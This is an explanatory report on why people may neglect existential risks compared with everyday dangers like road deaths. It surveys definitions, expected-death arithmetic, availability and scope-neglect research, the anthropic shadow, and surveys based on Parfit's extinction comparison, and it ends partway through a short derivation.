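# Why people neglect existential risk relative to everyday dangers, and whether recognising a risk must come before acting on it

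## What neglecting an existential risk means

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a loss so drastic that humanity never regains its prospects. Since the early 2000s some philosophers and researchers have argued that people and governments neglect such risks, giving them less attention, concern or money than they warrant, while dealing steadily with road accidents, house fires and other hazards that recur every year. The proposed explanations are partly psychological, concerning how people judge disasters that nobody has lived through, and partly institutional, concerning who would pay to prevent them. Those who make this argument usually also assume that people must recognise a danger before they can reduce it.

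### Existential, catastrophic and everyday risks

The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in *Existential Risks* (2002) that a risk is existential if its adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly they affect each one). A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a fatal car crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. An all-out nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union might have been existential. A smaller exchange between India and Pakistan would not be, in his view, because humanity as a whole would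 recover.

Extinction is only half of this definition. A later paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013), also counts futures in which people survive but never get much further, for instance under a stable world regime that permanently blocks technological change. American law is narrower. In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, Congress confined the term to outcomes that result in human extinction (quoted in Pielke, *Global Existential Risks*). Philosophers have not settled on a definition. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, weighs definitions based on lost potential against those based on lost expected value. Extinction counts under both Bostrom's wording and the Act's, so the arithmetic below uses extinction alone.

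A global catastrophic risk is a broader category. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), who carried out the assessment the Act called for, apply the term to incidents that could seriously harm civilisation worldwide or set it back. A world war fought with conventional weapons would qualify, though humanity could recover from it. An everyday risk is a hazard that recurs often enough for people to have statistics on it and personal experience of it. Road crashes, for example, kill enormous numbers of people. Any insurer can look up how many, and most adults know somebody who has been in one.

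Bostrom's definition also makes risk relative to what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk of its day because the people deciding whether to go ahead could not be sure. He compares it to an empty cave that, for all you know, might contain a hungry lion. So people can neglect a danger that was never physically possible, if the evidence they had at the time warranted more attention than they gave it.

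### Where the claim of neglect came from

In the 2002 paper, Bostrom remarked that scholars had produced more work on the life-habits of the dung fly than on existential risks. He offered several reasons. Many of the gravest risks come from technologies that researchers had only begun to understand, the subject is speculative and crosses disciplines, and people dislike thinking seriously about something so depressing. He also thought the ordinary ways of managing danger fail for existential risks, because societies learned to handle fires, epidemics and car accidents by trial and error, and nobody can learn from an extinction. Safety from extinction is also a global public good, which benefits everyone, including those who contribute nothing, so each party is tempted to leave the work to others.

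By 2013 Bostrom had supported the complaint with a count of academic papers. In Scopus, a database of scholarly literature, he found strikingly few on existential risk as of August 2012, compared with subjects he considered less important. The count is limited evidence of neglect, because a search for the general concept will miss much of the research that bears on individual existential risks without treating them as a class. He conceded in a note that there is a great deal of such research. He also pointed out that before 1945 there was arguably no existential risk that humans could influence, outside religious belief, so the lack of older work on the subject is partly reasonable.

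The psychological version of the claim appeared between those two papers, in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*. Yudkowsky reviewed errors of judgement that experimenters had already documented and argued that they would also distort thinking about global risks. People sometimes asked him why more people weren't doing something about an existential risk if it was real. His answers included that people remember no past extinctions, that films have taught them the world gets saved in the end, and that they check whether anyone else is alarmed before reacting themselves.

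Most of the experiments Yudkowsky drew on were about topics such as causes of death, flood insurance and oil-soaked birds, so applying their results to human extinction is an inference. Bostrom had already urged caution about this in 2002, writing that even firm evidence of bias about personal risks would not automatically apply to existential ones. Yudkowsky also warned that evidence of bias about a danger does not show how large the danger is. Estimating the yearly probability of an asteroid strike, for example, requires studying astronomy and the historical record, not psychology.

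### The standard that neglect requires

Attention, concern and money are separate, and a society can be short of one without being short of the others. Attention is the time and thought that go into, for example, research papers, news coverage or a minister's meeting. Concern is worry, or the wish that somebody would act. Money is what people and governments spend. Someone can watch a two-hour film about an asteroid strike without worrying about one. Someone else may worry about nuclear war but give no money towards preventing it, while her taxes fund an asteroid survey she has never heard of. Bostrom's dung fly comparison is evidence about scholarly attention, but it is little evidence about concern or money.

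People neglect a risk when they give it less attention or money than its probability, its severity and the chance of reducing it would justify. Giving a risk little or nothing is therefore not enough to establish neglect. A hilltop town that spends nothing on flood defences is not neglecting floods. Bostrom gives the example of a change in the state of the vacuum that starts in a remote galaxy and could in principle destroy the Earth at any moment. Nobody can do anything about it, so the right amount to spend on preventing it is presumably zero. Anyone who claims that a risk is neglected has to address its probability, its severity and the chance of reducing it.

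Whether a risk counts as neglected also depends on whose values set the standard. Bostrom distinguishes a decision maker's own preferences from an ethical judgement about what society ought to care about, and he uses the ethical judgement. The choice matters because a person who cares only about herself and her family may be sensible to ignore dangers she cannot affect, even though a society of such people does far too little about them.

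### A comparison with road deaths

Suppose that some danger has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone on Earth, and take the population as 8 billion. (The projection for July 2026 in the US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) is 8.2 billion.) The expected number of deaths is the product of the two:

8,000,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 800,000 a year

Road crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) release *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026). In *Global, regional, and national burden of road injuries 1990–2023*, van der Lubbe, Moberg and colleagues (2026) estimate 1.34 million deaths for 2023, with a range of 1.04 to 1.58 million. A yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 7,000 would match the WHO figure in expected deaths and be of the same order as the higher estimate.

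The 1 in 10,000 figure is only an illustration, but it is not unreasonably high. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that estimates of 10 to 20% for total existential risk this century were fairly typical among people who had examined the question, though he added that they rest heavily on subjective judgement. He also noted that the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, used an extinction probability of 0.1% a year in calculating how to discount the future. At that rate, the expected toll would be 8 million deaths a year, about seven times the number on the roads.

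Expected deaths are averages, which people do not observe directly. Under the illustrative risk, 9,999 years in 10,000 would pass without a death from this cause, while people die on the roads every day. The years without deaths are misleading because small probabilities accumulate (Future of Humanity Institute, 2017). A chance of 1 in 10,000 a year comes to about 1% over a century.

The sum also treats the probability as known. For road deaths, the top of the researchers' range is about one and a half times the bottom. For an unprecedented disaster the uncertainty can run to several powers of ten, and Bostrom argues that most of the risk may lie in the chance that the experts have miscalculated. To see how, suppose that analysts put the yearly probability of some catastrophe at one in a million. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance of a serious flaw in their work, and that if the flaw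 is there the real probability is 1 in 1,000. The overall probability is then

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

or about 1 in 91,000. That is eleven times what the analysts calculated, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. Such errors do occur. Yudkowsky cites the Castle Bravo nuclear test, which yielded 15 megatons where its designers expected four to eight, because they had overlooked a reaction in one isotope of lithium. Still, the 1% and the 1 in 1,000 in this example are guesses, and anyone who wants a frightening answer can guess higher. Bostrom saw the danger himself: people could use speculative risks as a pretext for aggression or for an oppressive security apparatus, and the net effect might be more existential risk.

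The calculation leaves out how far anyone can reduce the risk, which may be the most important omission when setting a budget. Halving the illustrative risk would avert 400,000 expected deaths a year, while halving road deaths from their 2025 level would avert 580,000. Ways to reduce road deaths are already familiar. A good motorcycle helmet, for example, cuts the rider's risk of dying in a crash more than sixfold, according to WHO. It is much harder to estimate how far a given amount of money would reduce the risk from an engineered virus or a badly programmed superintelligence, both of which were on Bostrom's 2002 list. Van der Lubbe and colleagues report that investment in road safety also lags behind what the international target requires, so road safety isn't a benchmark of adequate effort, and both risks could be underfunded.

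A 1 in 10,000 chance that everyone dies is a 1 in 10,000 chance that you die, which is not far below the average person's yearly chance of dying on the road. Self-interest alone would seem to call for similar concern about both, except that you can lower your risk on the road by wearing a seat belt, while you can do almost nothing on your own to prevent extinction.

Extinction would also prevent future people from being born. Bostrom estimates that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length are still to come. A 1 in 10,000 annual chance of losing them is an expected loss of a trillion lives a year, more than a million times the figure of 800,000. Bostrom states the assumptions behind this: a life counts the same whenever someone lives it, and lives that depend on our choices count as much as existing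 ones. Not everyone accepts these assumptions. The philosopher James Lenman, whom Bostrom cites, has argued that it is largely a matter of indifference when humanity ends, provided that it does not end too soon. Someone who agrees with Lenman must still count the 800,000, which makes the risk comparable to road deaths but is not enough to make it outweigh everything else.

### Who recognises a risk

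In this report, an agent recognises a risk when it judges the risk real enough to bear on what it does. The agent need not be certain of the danger, but having heard of it is not enough. Almost everyone has heard that an asteroid could hit the Earth, but very few people have changed a decision because of it.

It also matters who recognises the risk. As Yudkowsky tells it, when the physicist Leo Szilard proposed that a fission chain reaction could power nuclear weapons, Enrico Fermi replied "Nuts!" because he thought the possibility too remote to investigate. Szilard had recognised a danger that an equally qualified colleague had not. Experts as a group recognise a danger when the people competent to judge it share the view that the question needs an answer. Robert Oppenheimer's order for a study of atmospheric ignition before the first atomic test is a fair example, though the public knew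 nothing about the study.

A government recognises a risk when its officials or legislators write it into a law, a plan or a budget. The 2022 Act did this for a class of dangers by requiring the Secretary of Homeland Security to have them assessed. The examples in the Senate bill behind it were severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change and emerging technologies. An assessment does not make any of these less likely, so a government can recognise a risk without mitigating it, that is, without taking any step that lowers the probability or severity of the harm. Public recognition depends on how many people share the judgement. Bostrom wanted more of it in 2002 because he thought constructive political debate about countermeasures would otherwise be impossible.

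This raises the questions of why people neglect dangers to the whole of humanity, if they do, and whether somebody must recognise such a danger before anyone can reduce it. In 2013, Bostrom came close to saying that recognition must come first when he wrote that support for research and mitigation could not build until the basic concepts existed. But he had noted in his earlier paper that disease monitoring, stockpiles of antiviral drugs and rehearsed quarantines would reduce the risk of an existential pandemic as well as a limited one. A health ministry could therefore reduce the existential risk while preparing for nothing worse than influenza.

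## How people judge the probability of disasters they have never seen

To recognise a danger, a person needs at least a rough idea of how likely it is, and people rarely have statistics. In the early 1970s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people often rely on memory instead, judging an event likely if examples of it come to mind easily. They called this shortcut availability. Yudkowsky illustrates it with one of their experiments. More English words have R as their third letter than start with R, but most people guess the opposite, because it is much easier to think of words by their first letter.

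Availability usually works, because common events are easier to remember than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency, such as a gruesome photograph, makes an event memorable, and it can fail when there is nothing to remember. The journalist Bryan Walsh thinks this is one reason people ignore asteroids, supervolcanoes and other existential risks. Quist's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* quotes Walsh's 2019 book *End Times*: "These threats have no availability to us, so we treat them as unreal".

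### Guessing what kills people

The best-known evidence on availability and danger comes from *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978), which tested how people in Eugene, Oregon, judged 41 causes of death. In the first experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, picked the more common cause of death in each of 106 pairs and estimated how many times more common it was. They generally chose correctly when one cause killed at least twice as many people as the other, but some of their errors were very large. Strokes killed 85% more Americans than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose stroke. The students also thought that tornadoes killed more people than asthma, when asthma killed about 20 times as many.

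In a later experiment, Lichtenstein and colleagues told 40 students that road accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate the toll from each of the other causes. Some of the results, averaged so that a few wild guesses would not dominate, were these:

| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Students' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | 0 | 88 |
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
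| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |

The students overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. Some of this error comes from how people handle numbers. A separate group, who were first told that electrocution killed 1,000 people a year, gave lower estimates for most causes, including 37 deaths for smallpox. But the students also ranked some causes in the wrong order, guessing that homicide killed about four times as many people as diabetes, when diabetes killed twice as many.

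Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that newspapers were partly responsible. Over 184 days, the local paper reported 278 deaths from homicide but only 29 from suicide, although suicide was more common. It reported 36 deaths from tornadoes and none from diabetes or breast cancer. Warning people about the problem did not help. The researchers showed a new set of students 19 of the worst answers from the first experiment and asked them to do better. Students who also read an explanation of how publicity and vividness mislead people improved on 53.8% of the answers, on average, compared with 52.4% for those who did not read it.

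Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic followed this up in 1979 by examining two newspapers on opposite coasts of the United States, in alternate months over a year. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) summarises the results. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide, but the papers ran about three times as many articles on homicide. The number of deaths the papers reported from each cause correlated at about 0.70 with the number people guessed. When Combs and Slovic held the true death tolls constant, the correlations rose to 0.89 for one paper and 0.85 for the other, so people tended to err in the same direction as the press. Slovic and colleagues add that the influence could run the other way, with editors covering what readers already think important.

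The idea that the news distorts people's sense of what kills them became standard in textbooks. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, tested it by combining the original data with two later studies of the same causes of death, one of 45 people in Germany and one of 85 in Switzerland. He sorted the causes into dramatic and undramatic ones and compared how each ranked in the media, in people's guesses and in the official statistics. In all three countries the media gave dramatic deaths too much prominence. (Several major American newspapers still did so between 1999 and 2020. Media Bias Detector's *Death in the News* found one mention of heart disease for every 323 deaths from it, and about 100 times as many mentions per death for homicide.) But people's guesses leaned towards dramatic deaths only in the original American data. Taken together, the three sets of guesses were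 about seven times more probable if people had no such leaning than if they had one.

Pachur found that people's guesses tracked how many deaths from each cause they could recall in their own social circles. He notes that this concerns estimates of frequency, and that news coverage may still affect how worried people are. If he is right, a different version of Walsh's explanation might still hold. People may discount what they have only read about and rely on what has happened to people they know, none of whom have died in an extinction.

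Research on floods also suggests that people rely heavily on experience. The geographer Robert Kates, quoted by Slovic and colleagues, found in 1962 that people on flood plains treated recent floods as an upper limit on the losses worth worrying about. He attributed this to "the inability of individuals to conceptualize floods that have never occurred". Yudkowsky cites evidence that people take fewer precautions when dams and levees stop the smaller floods, and that the rare flood that gets through then does so much damage that the average yearly loss rises.

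### Learning the odds from a description or from experience

When people choose between gambles, the weight they give to a rare loss depends on how they learned about it. They tend to choose as if the loss were more likely than it is when they have read the odds, and less likely than it is when they have learned by trying the gamble.

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) studied how 100 students in Israel made risky choices. One problem resembled a decision about insurance. Students could accept a certain loss of 3 points, worth two cents each, or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss is slightly better, because the gamble loses 3.2 points on average. Of the students who read these odds on a screen, 64% took the certain loss. Other students saw only two buttons. They could press these as often as they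 liked to see sample outcomes, then made one choice that counted. Of this group, 28% took the certain loss.

Students who read the odds were much keener to avoid a gamble when the possible loss was large and unlikely. In another problem, the choice was between a certain loss of 3 points and an 80% chance of losing 4. The averages were the same as before, but only 28% of those who read the odds took the certain loss, compared with 64% when the gamble carried a rare, large loss. This difference is stronger evidence that they gave the rare loss too much weight than the 64% alone, because the 64% chose the better bet.

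The students who pressed buttons mostly didn't press them enough. They typically tried each one about seven times. The probability of trying the gamble seven times without once seeing the loss of 32 is

0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

so about half of the people who sample that much will see a gamble that appears to cost nothing. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, later analysed more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people in experiments of this type. They found that the gap was robust, though it varied with the structure of the problem, and that small samples were its largest cause. Some of the gap remained even when they all but eliminated the effect of small samples, so people may also weigh the same odds differently when they learn them from experience.

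The chance of most catastrophes in any one year is far below 10%. In *Human decision making in black swan situations*, Perfors and Van Dam (2018) tested chances as low as 1 in 10,000. They gave 519 Americans points worth 30 to 70 cents and offered them two bets. When only one bet carried a tiny chance of losing everything, people slightly preferred the other. When both did, most people chose the bet with the larger prize, although it was 15 times as likely to lose them everything. In a second experiment, the chances of losing everything were ten times higher, which made the bet with the larger prize a bad one, but more people still chose it than the other bet. People noticed the risk but took little account of its size. They might be more careful with their lives than with a few cents, but the results are a reason to doubt that quoting a more exact probability of extinction would change many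 minds.

People can learn about extinction risk only from descriptions. The results for described gambles suggest that someone who reads an estimate of the risk and thinks about it will, if anything, give the risk too much weight. Most people never look up an estimate, though, and every day they see that the world has not ended. They may well treat those days as a sample and conclude that the risk is negligible. This is a conjecture, because researchers cannot include extinction as an outcome in the button experiment.

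### Survival as evidence of safety

Suppose that a disaster has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year. The probability of getting through 50 years without seeing it is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

Most people with 50 years of experience would therefore never have seen the disaster. With road accidents, people can make up for their limited experience by pooling what they know, because millions of drivers face the risk separately every day. Pooling doesn't help with a disaster that strikes the whole world, because everyone has observed the same 50 years.

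Fifty years without a disaster are still some evidence that the risk is low. Someone who starts out thinking the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or practically zero should, after those 50 years, give the higher figure a probability of about 38%. After 500 years without a disaster, that probability would fall below 1%. For an ordinary disaster, a long enough record without one is good evidence of safety.

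Extinction is the extreme case, because no one can have lived through it. Anyone who looks back over human history will find that humanity has survived so far, whether the risk was high or low. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this problem the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper. It also makes disasters that people sometimes survive look rarer than they are, and the effect is stronger for deadlier disasters. If half of 1,000 Earth-like planets suffer a catastrophe that kills everyone in nine cases out of ten, 450 planets lose all their people. Of the 550 planets that are still inhabited, only 50 have had the catastrophe. A survivor who judged by the history of those 550 planets would put the chance of the catastrophe at about 9%, when it was really 50%.

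Some people dispute that our survival is such weak evidence about the risk of disaster. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of expert marksmen and finds that they have all missed. Although he could not have observed any other outcome, he would be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, our survival is evidence that the risk has been low, because we were more likely to survive if it was.

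This disagreement matters most for natural hazards. Our species is at least 200,000 years old. If the natural risk of extinction had been 1 in 10,000 every year, the chance of surviving that long would have been about 1 in 500 million. If survival counts as ordinary evidence, the natural risk must be far lower than 1 in 10,000 a year. If it doesn't, researchers have to rely on evidence that does not depend on our having survived, such as the number of craters on the Moon.

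Whichever side is right about the anthropic shadow, the record for dangers that people have created is too short to be reassuring. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. If they had carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing human extinction in each of those years, humanity would have had a 92% chance of surviving until now. At 1 in 100 a year, the chance would still have been 44%. So people are mistaken to feel reassured about recent technologies because humanity has not gone extinct.

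Humans may have come closest to extinction when the Toba supervolcano erupted about 75,000 years ago. Yudkowsky mentions genetic evidence that only a few thousand people survived, though other researchers dispute this. The eruption happened long before writing, so it doesn't come to mind when people today judge the probability of extinction.

### Extinction in films and the news

Films can make it easier for people to imagine things that have never happened. Slovic and colleagues warned that vivid films such as *Jaws* and *The China Syndrome*, which is about an accident at a nuclear power plant, could seriously distort people's judgements of risk. They thought that just discussing an unlikely hazard might make it seem more likely. Their example was the 1970s debate over recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. Leading researchers raised the remote possibility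 that newly created organisms would cause contamination, and quickly regretted it. Scarier scenarios attracted more publicity, and many people forgot that the danger was hypothetical.

This creates a difficulty for Walsh's argument. His list of existential risks includes asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war, artificial intelligence and hostile aliens, and films have shown each of them destroying the world. Many people remember watching an asteroid wipe out a city at the cinema, although nobody remembers it happening in real life.

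Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, argue that people worry too much about some dangers for this reason. Their main example is Skynet, the computer system that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. They distinguish worry that grows because of new evidence from worry that grows for other reasons. A film with appealing actors, for example, could make people more anxious about climate change without telling them anything new. They accept that ChatGPT gave people some real grounds to worry more about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses human intelligence. But they suspect that part of the increase came from Skynet, and that it leaves people with less worry for climate change, which is harder to picture as a villain.

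They offer this as a conjecture and do not measure how much anyone worries. They also decline to estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is, so it is hard to establish that people worry about it too much. If people had been paying far too little attention to the danger, a frightening film might have moved them closer to the right amount, even though a film is not evidence. Their argument does show that a threat can be easy to imagine without real examples.

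A vivid scenario may also distract people from the ones they haven't pictured. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which students saw a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start and estimated how often each was the cause. Some saw the full diagram, while others saw a version that left out half of the main causes and should have assigned those failures to the category "all other problems". In one group that saw a shortened diagram, the share for that category should have risen from about 8% to 47%, but it only doubled. Experienced mechanics did almost as badly. Someone whose idea of extinction comes from films about robots and asteroids could similarly mistake those few scenarios for nearly the whole risk.

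Availability therefore predicts that people will overestimate the probability of existential risks they can easily picture and underestimate the probability of others. It could explain why a person fears a robot uprising more than a supervolcano. It would explain why people neglect existential risks in general only if they disregard fiction and news and go by what has happened to themselves and people they know. Pachur's findings make that possible, but his data concern familiar causes of death such as strokes and floods, so they don't directly show how people judge dangers nobody has experienced.

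At most, availability would explain why people think extinction is improbable. Someone who believes there is a 10% chance of human extinction this century, but gives it no further thought, has not underestimated the probability by any ordinary standard. Her neglect must have some other cause, such as a belief that she can do nothing about it, or scope neglect, the tendency to value preventing a harm about equally however many people it would kill.

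## How people value the loss of humanity

The best-known evidence of scope neglect comes from a 1992 survey by William Desvousges and colleagues. They asked people how much they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. Some people read that 2,000 birds a year were at stake, while others read 20,000 or 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so people offered only 10% more to save a hundred times as many birds.

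Daniel Kahneman thought that people imagine one exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil and base the amount they would pay on how bad the image makes them feel. The image is the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000. The philosopher Toby Ord applies a similar idea to war in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He argues that people think of any nuclear war as an utter disaster, so they fail to distinguish a war between countries with a handful of weapons from one that might kill a thousand times as many people and destroy humanity's future.

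### Paying for birds, forests and lives

Exxon, whose tanker the *Exxon Valdez* had run aground in Alaska in 1989, paid for the bird study. Governments could use such surveys to claim damages, so the company stood to gain if they looked unreliable. The design also had a weakness, because the researchers gave the deaths as percentages of the bird population as well as in numbers. The largest percentage was only about 2%, so anyone who went by the percentages was comparing very small numbers.

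People can have good reasons for paying little more for a much larger benefit. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, collected 13 explanations for this from research on environmental surveys. One is that fixed costs take up much of a household's income, leaving little to spend on protecting birds, however many there are. Another is that people value each extra unit of a good less than the last. In a survey about giant pandas, people would pay $0.72 a hectare for the first five hectares of habitat, but practically nothing for one more hectare once there were 200. A less flattering explanation is that people pay for the satisfaction of giving to a good cause, and a small cause provides that about as well as a large one.

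Lopes and Kipperberg also analysed a Norwegian survey in which four groups of people each considered an Arctic oil spill of a different size. People offered an average of 1,086 kroner to prevent a small spill and 1,869 to prevent a very large one, the only statistically clear difference between any two sizes. The amounts followed the size of the spill more closely when the researchers accounted for how likely people thought the prevention was to happen.

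Economists measure this responsiveness by the scope elasticity, which is the percentage increase in what people will pay for each 1% increase in the benefit. It would be 1 if people paid in strict proportion to the benefit. In the bird survey it was about 0.02. Chung (2025), in *Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?*, found a much higher figure of nearly 0.6 for protecting the Amazon rainforest. People spent nine minutes watching a video of the forest or exploring it in virtual reality, then said what they would pay to protect 20% of it and to protect 50%. At an elasticity of 0.6, people would pay roughly 70% more to protect two and a half times as much forest. But each person valued both programmes, so the difference in size was hard to miss, whereas each person in the bird survey saw only one number. Chung also cites a 2017 review by Burrows and colleagues of 59 studies of things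 that people value without using. In 27 of these, groups asked about a larger benefit did not offer reliably more than separate groups asked about a smaller one.

The bird survey is therefore an extreme case, but even when human lives are at stake, people seldom offer to pay in proportion to the risk. Yudkowsky cites a study of drinking water in which people offered about four times as much to remove a risk of death 600 times as high.

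None of this is much evidence of how bad people think extinction would be, because they couldn't pay in proportion to the number of lives even if they wanted to. Someone who offers $80 to save 2,000 lives would have to offer $320 million to save all eight billion people, which is four million times as many.

### Whether feeling fades as victims multiply

People are more likely to help when they feel something for the victims. In *If I look at the mass I will never act*, Slovic (2007) argues that this feeling does not grow in proportion to the number of victims, an effect he calls psychic numbing. He quotes the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi, who said he would risk his life for one suffering man but said of nuclear war, "I am unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million."

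Slovic compares people's diminishing sensitivity to deaths with the way they see light. Perceived brightness grows more slowly than physical intensity. In some experiments it grows with the square root, so a light four times as intense looks only twice as bright. If feelings about deaths also followed the square root, a disaster that killed a hundred times as many people would feel ten times as bad. The deaths of 80% of humanity would feel about 89% as bad as the deaths of everyone, since √0.8 ≈ 0.89. The square root is only an illustration, because nobody has established the right exponent for deaths.

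Much of the experimental evidence concerns the number of people in danger rather than the number who die. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues found in two experiments that people thought saving a fixed number of lives was more beneficial when fewer lives were at risk. Slovic describes another of their experiments, in which people said how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000.

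These results have only partly held up. In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) ran preregistered replications of the two experiments on saving a fixed number of lives, with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. Both replications of one experiment found numbing. In all three replications of the other, people preferred to save lives where more people were at risk, the opposite of the original result. The researchers suggest that how people make the comparison and whether they put their own country first may matter, but they did not establish the cause.

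Even if people care about the proportion they save, this may not make them neglect extinction. A measure that prevents extinction saves 100% of the people at risk, but one that lowers the yearly chance of extinction from 0.02% to 0.01% may sound like a tiny improvement. The experiments suggest that how a measure is worded could matter a good deal, but they don't test this.

Slovic also makes the stronger claim that compassion can collapse as soon as there is more than one victim. Part of his evidence is the identifiable victim effect, in which people give more to a particular person than to victims they know only as statistics. In an experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic, people could donate up to $5 of their earnings to Save the Children. They gave much more after reading about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, than after reading about millions of hungry people across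 Africa. Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov found that Israelis gave more towards treating one sick child than towards treating a group of eight, although the total cost was the same.

Preregistered replications have not supported either finding. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records that Maier and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on Rokia and found no effect at all. They also reanalysed 22 earlier experiments on identifiable victims. After they allowed for the tendency of journals to publish positive results, the average effect was practically zero. Another team repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments with 1,835 Americans, who imagined having up to $5 to give. They offered about the same for one child as for eight, whether or not they saw names and photographs. (Many offered the full $5, which may have hidden some differences.)

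The failed replications weaken the claim that people care less about eight children than about one. They do not show that people care eight times as much about eight, and offering the same amount for eight children as for one is itself a kind of scope neglect.

### Parfit's comparison

It costs nothing to say that one outcome is worse than another, so a question about badness avoids the problem of limited budgets. The philosopher Derek Parfit proposed one in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. He imagined three outcomes:

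- peace
- a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population
- a nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, the death of 99% of people, and the death of everyone. Almost anyone would say that peace is the best and extinction the worst. Parfit asked whether the difference is greater between peace and 99% dead or between 99% and 100% dead. He expected most people to choose the first, which contains nearly all the deaths. He thought the second was much greater, because the surviving 1% could rebuild, and civilisation might last vastly longer than the few thousand years it has lasted so far.

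Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of the question to about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. They replaced peace with "no catastrophe", left the catastrophe unspecified, and lowered its death toll from 99% of people to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe first and extinction last then chose which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead or the one between 80% and 100% dead. The researchers counted people who chose the second as finding extinction uniquely bad.

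Only 23% of the British public and 19% of the American public found extinction uniquely bad in the basic version. The researchers also wrote four other versions and gave each to a different group. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras instead of humans. In another, it made people sterile without killing them. A third added a reminder that humanity could still have a long future after losing most of its people, but would have none if everyone died. The last described a utopia in which survivors eventually recovered and their descendants lived for a very long time without war, crime or depression.

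Schubert and colleagues also tested Oxford students and a small group of people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. They recruited this group partly through a newsletter on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The table gives the share of each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
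|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested | not tested |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not tested | not tested |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | not tested | not tested |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

These percentages leave out people who ranked the outcomes in another order, including 17% of the British public and 34% of the students in the basic version. Counting them as not finding extinction uniquely bad lowers the British figure from 23% to 19% in the basic version and from 77% to 67% in the utopia version, so the large gap between the two versions remains.

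Schubert and colleagues offer two explanations for why so few people found extinction uniquely bad in the basic version. One is that people feel strongly for the victims and so focus on the deaths. The other is that they overlook the long-term consequences. The zebra and sterility versions were meant to weaken the feeling for victims, and both raised the share who found extinction uniquely bad, though the increase for sterility among Americans could have been due to chance. But people may also think about zebras differently because they are used to hearing endangered animals discussed as species.

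The reminder may have done more than draw attention to the future, because people who read it were also told that humanity could recover from losing most of its population. Some readers of the basic version may have doubted this. Someone who thinks a catastrophe that killed 80% of people would end civilisation anyway has little reason to see the deaths of the remaining 20% as the greater loss, however much they care about future generations.

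The people devoted to reducing existential risk differed sharply from everyone else. Schubert and colleagues suggest that finding extinction uniquely bad may be a key motive for working to prevent it. Being active in that movement could also lead people to this view, since they have quite possibly read Parfit. Only 28 people in this group answered the basic version's final question.

### Whether the answers show a bias or a moral view

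A little algebra shows how much a person must care about the future to find extinction uniquely bad. Let D be the badness of everyone alive dying, leaving aside any effect on the future, and suppose that it is proportional to the number of deaths. Let F be the badness of losing all later generations. If humanity would recover from the smaller catastrophe, the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dead is 0.8D, and the difference between 80% and 100% dead is 0.2D + F. The latter is greater only if

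F > 0.6D

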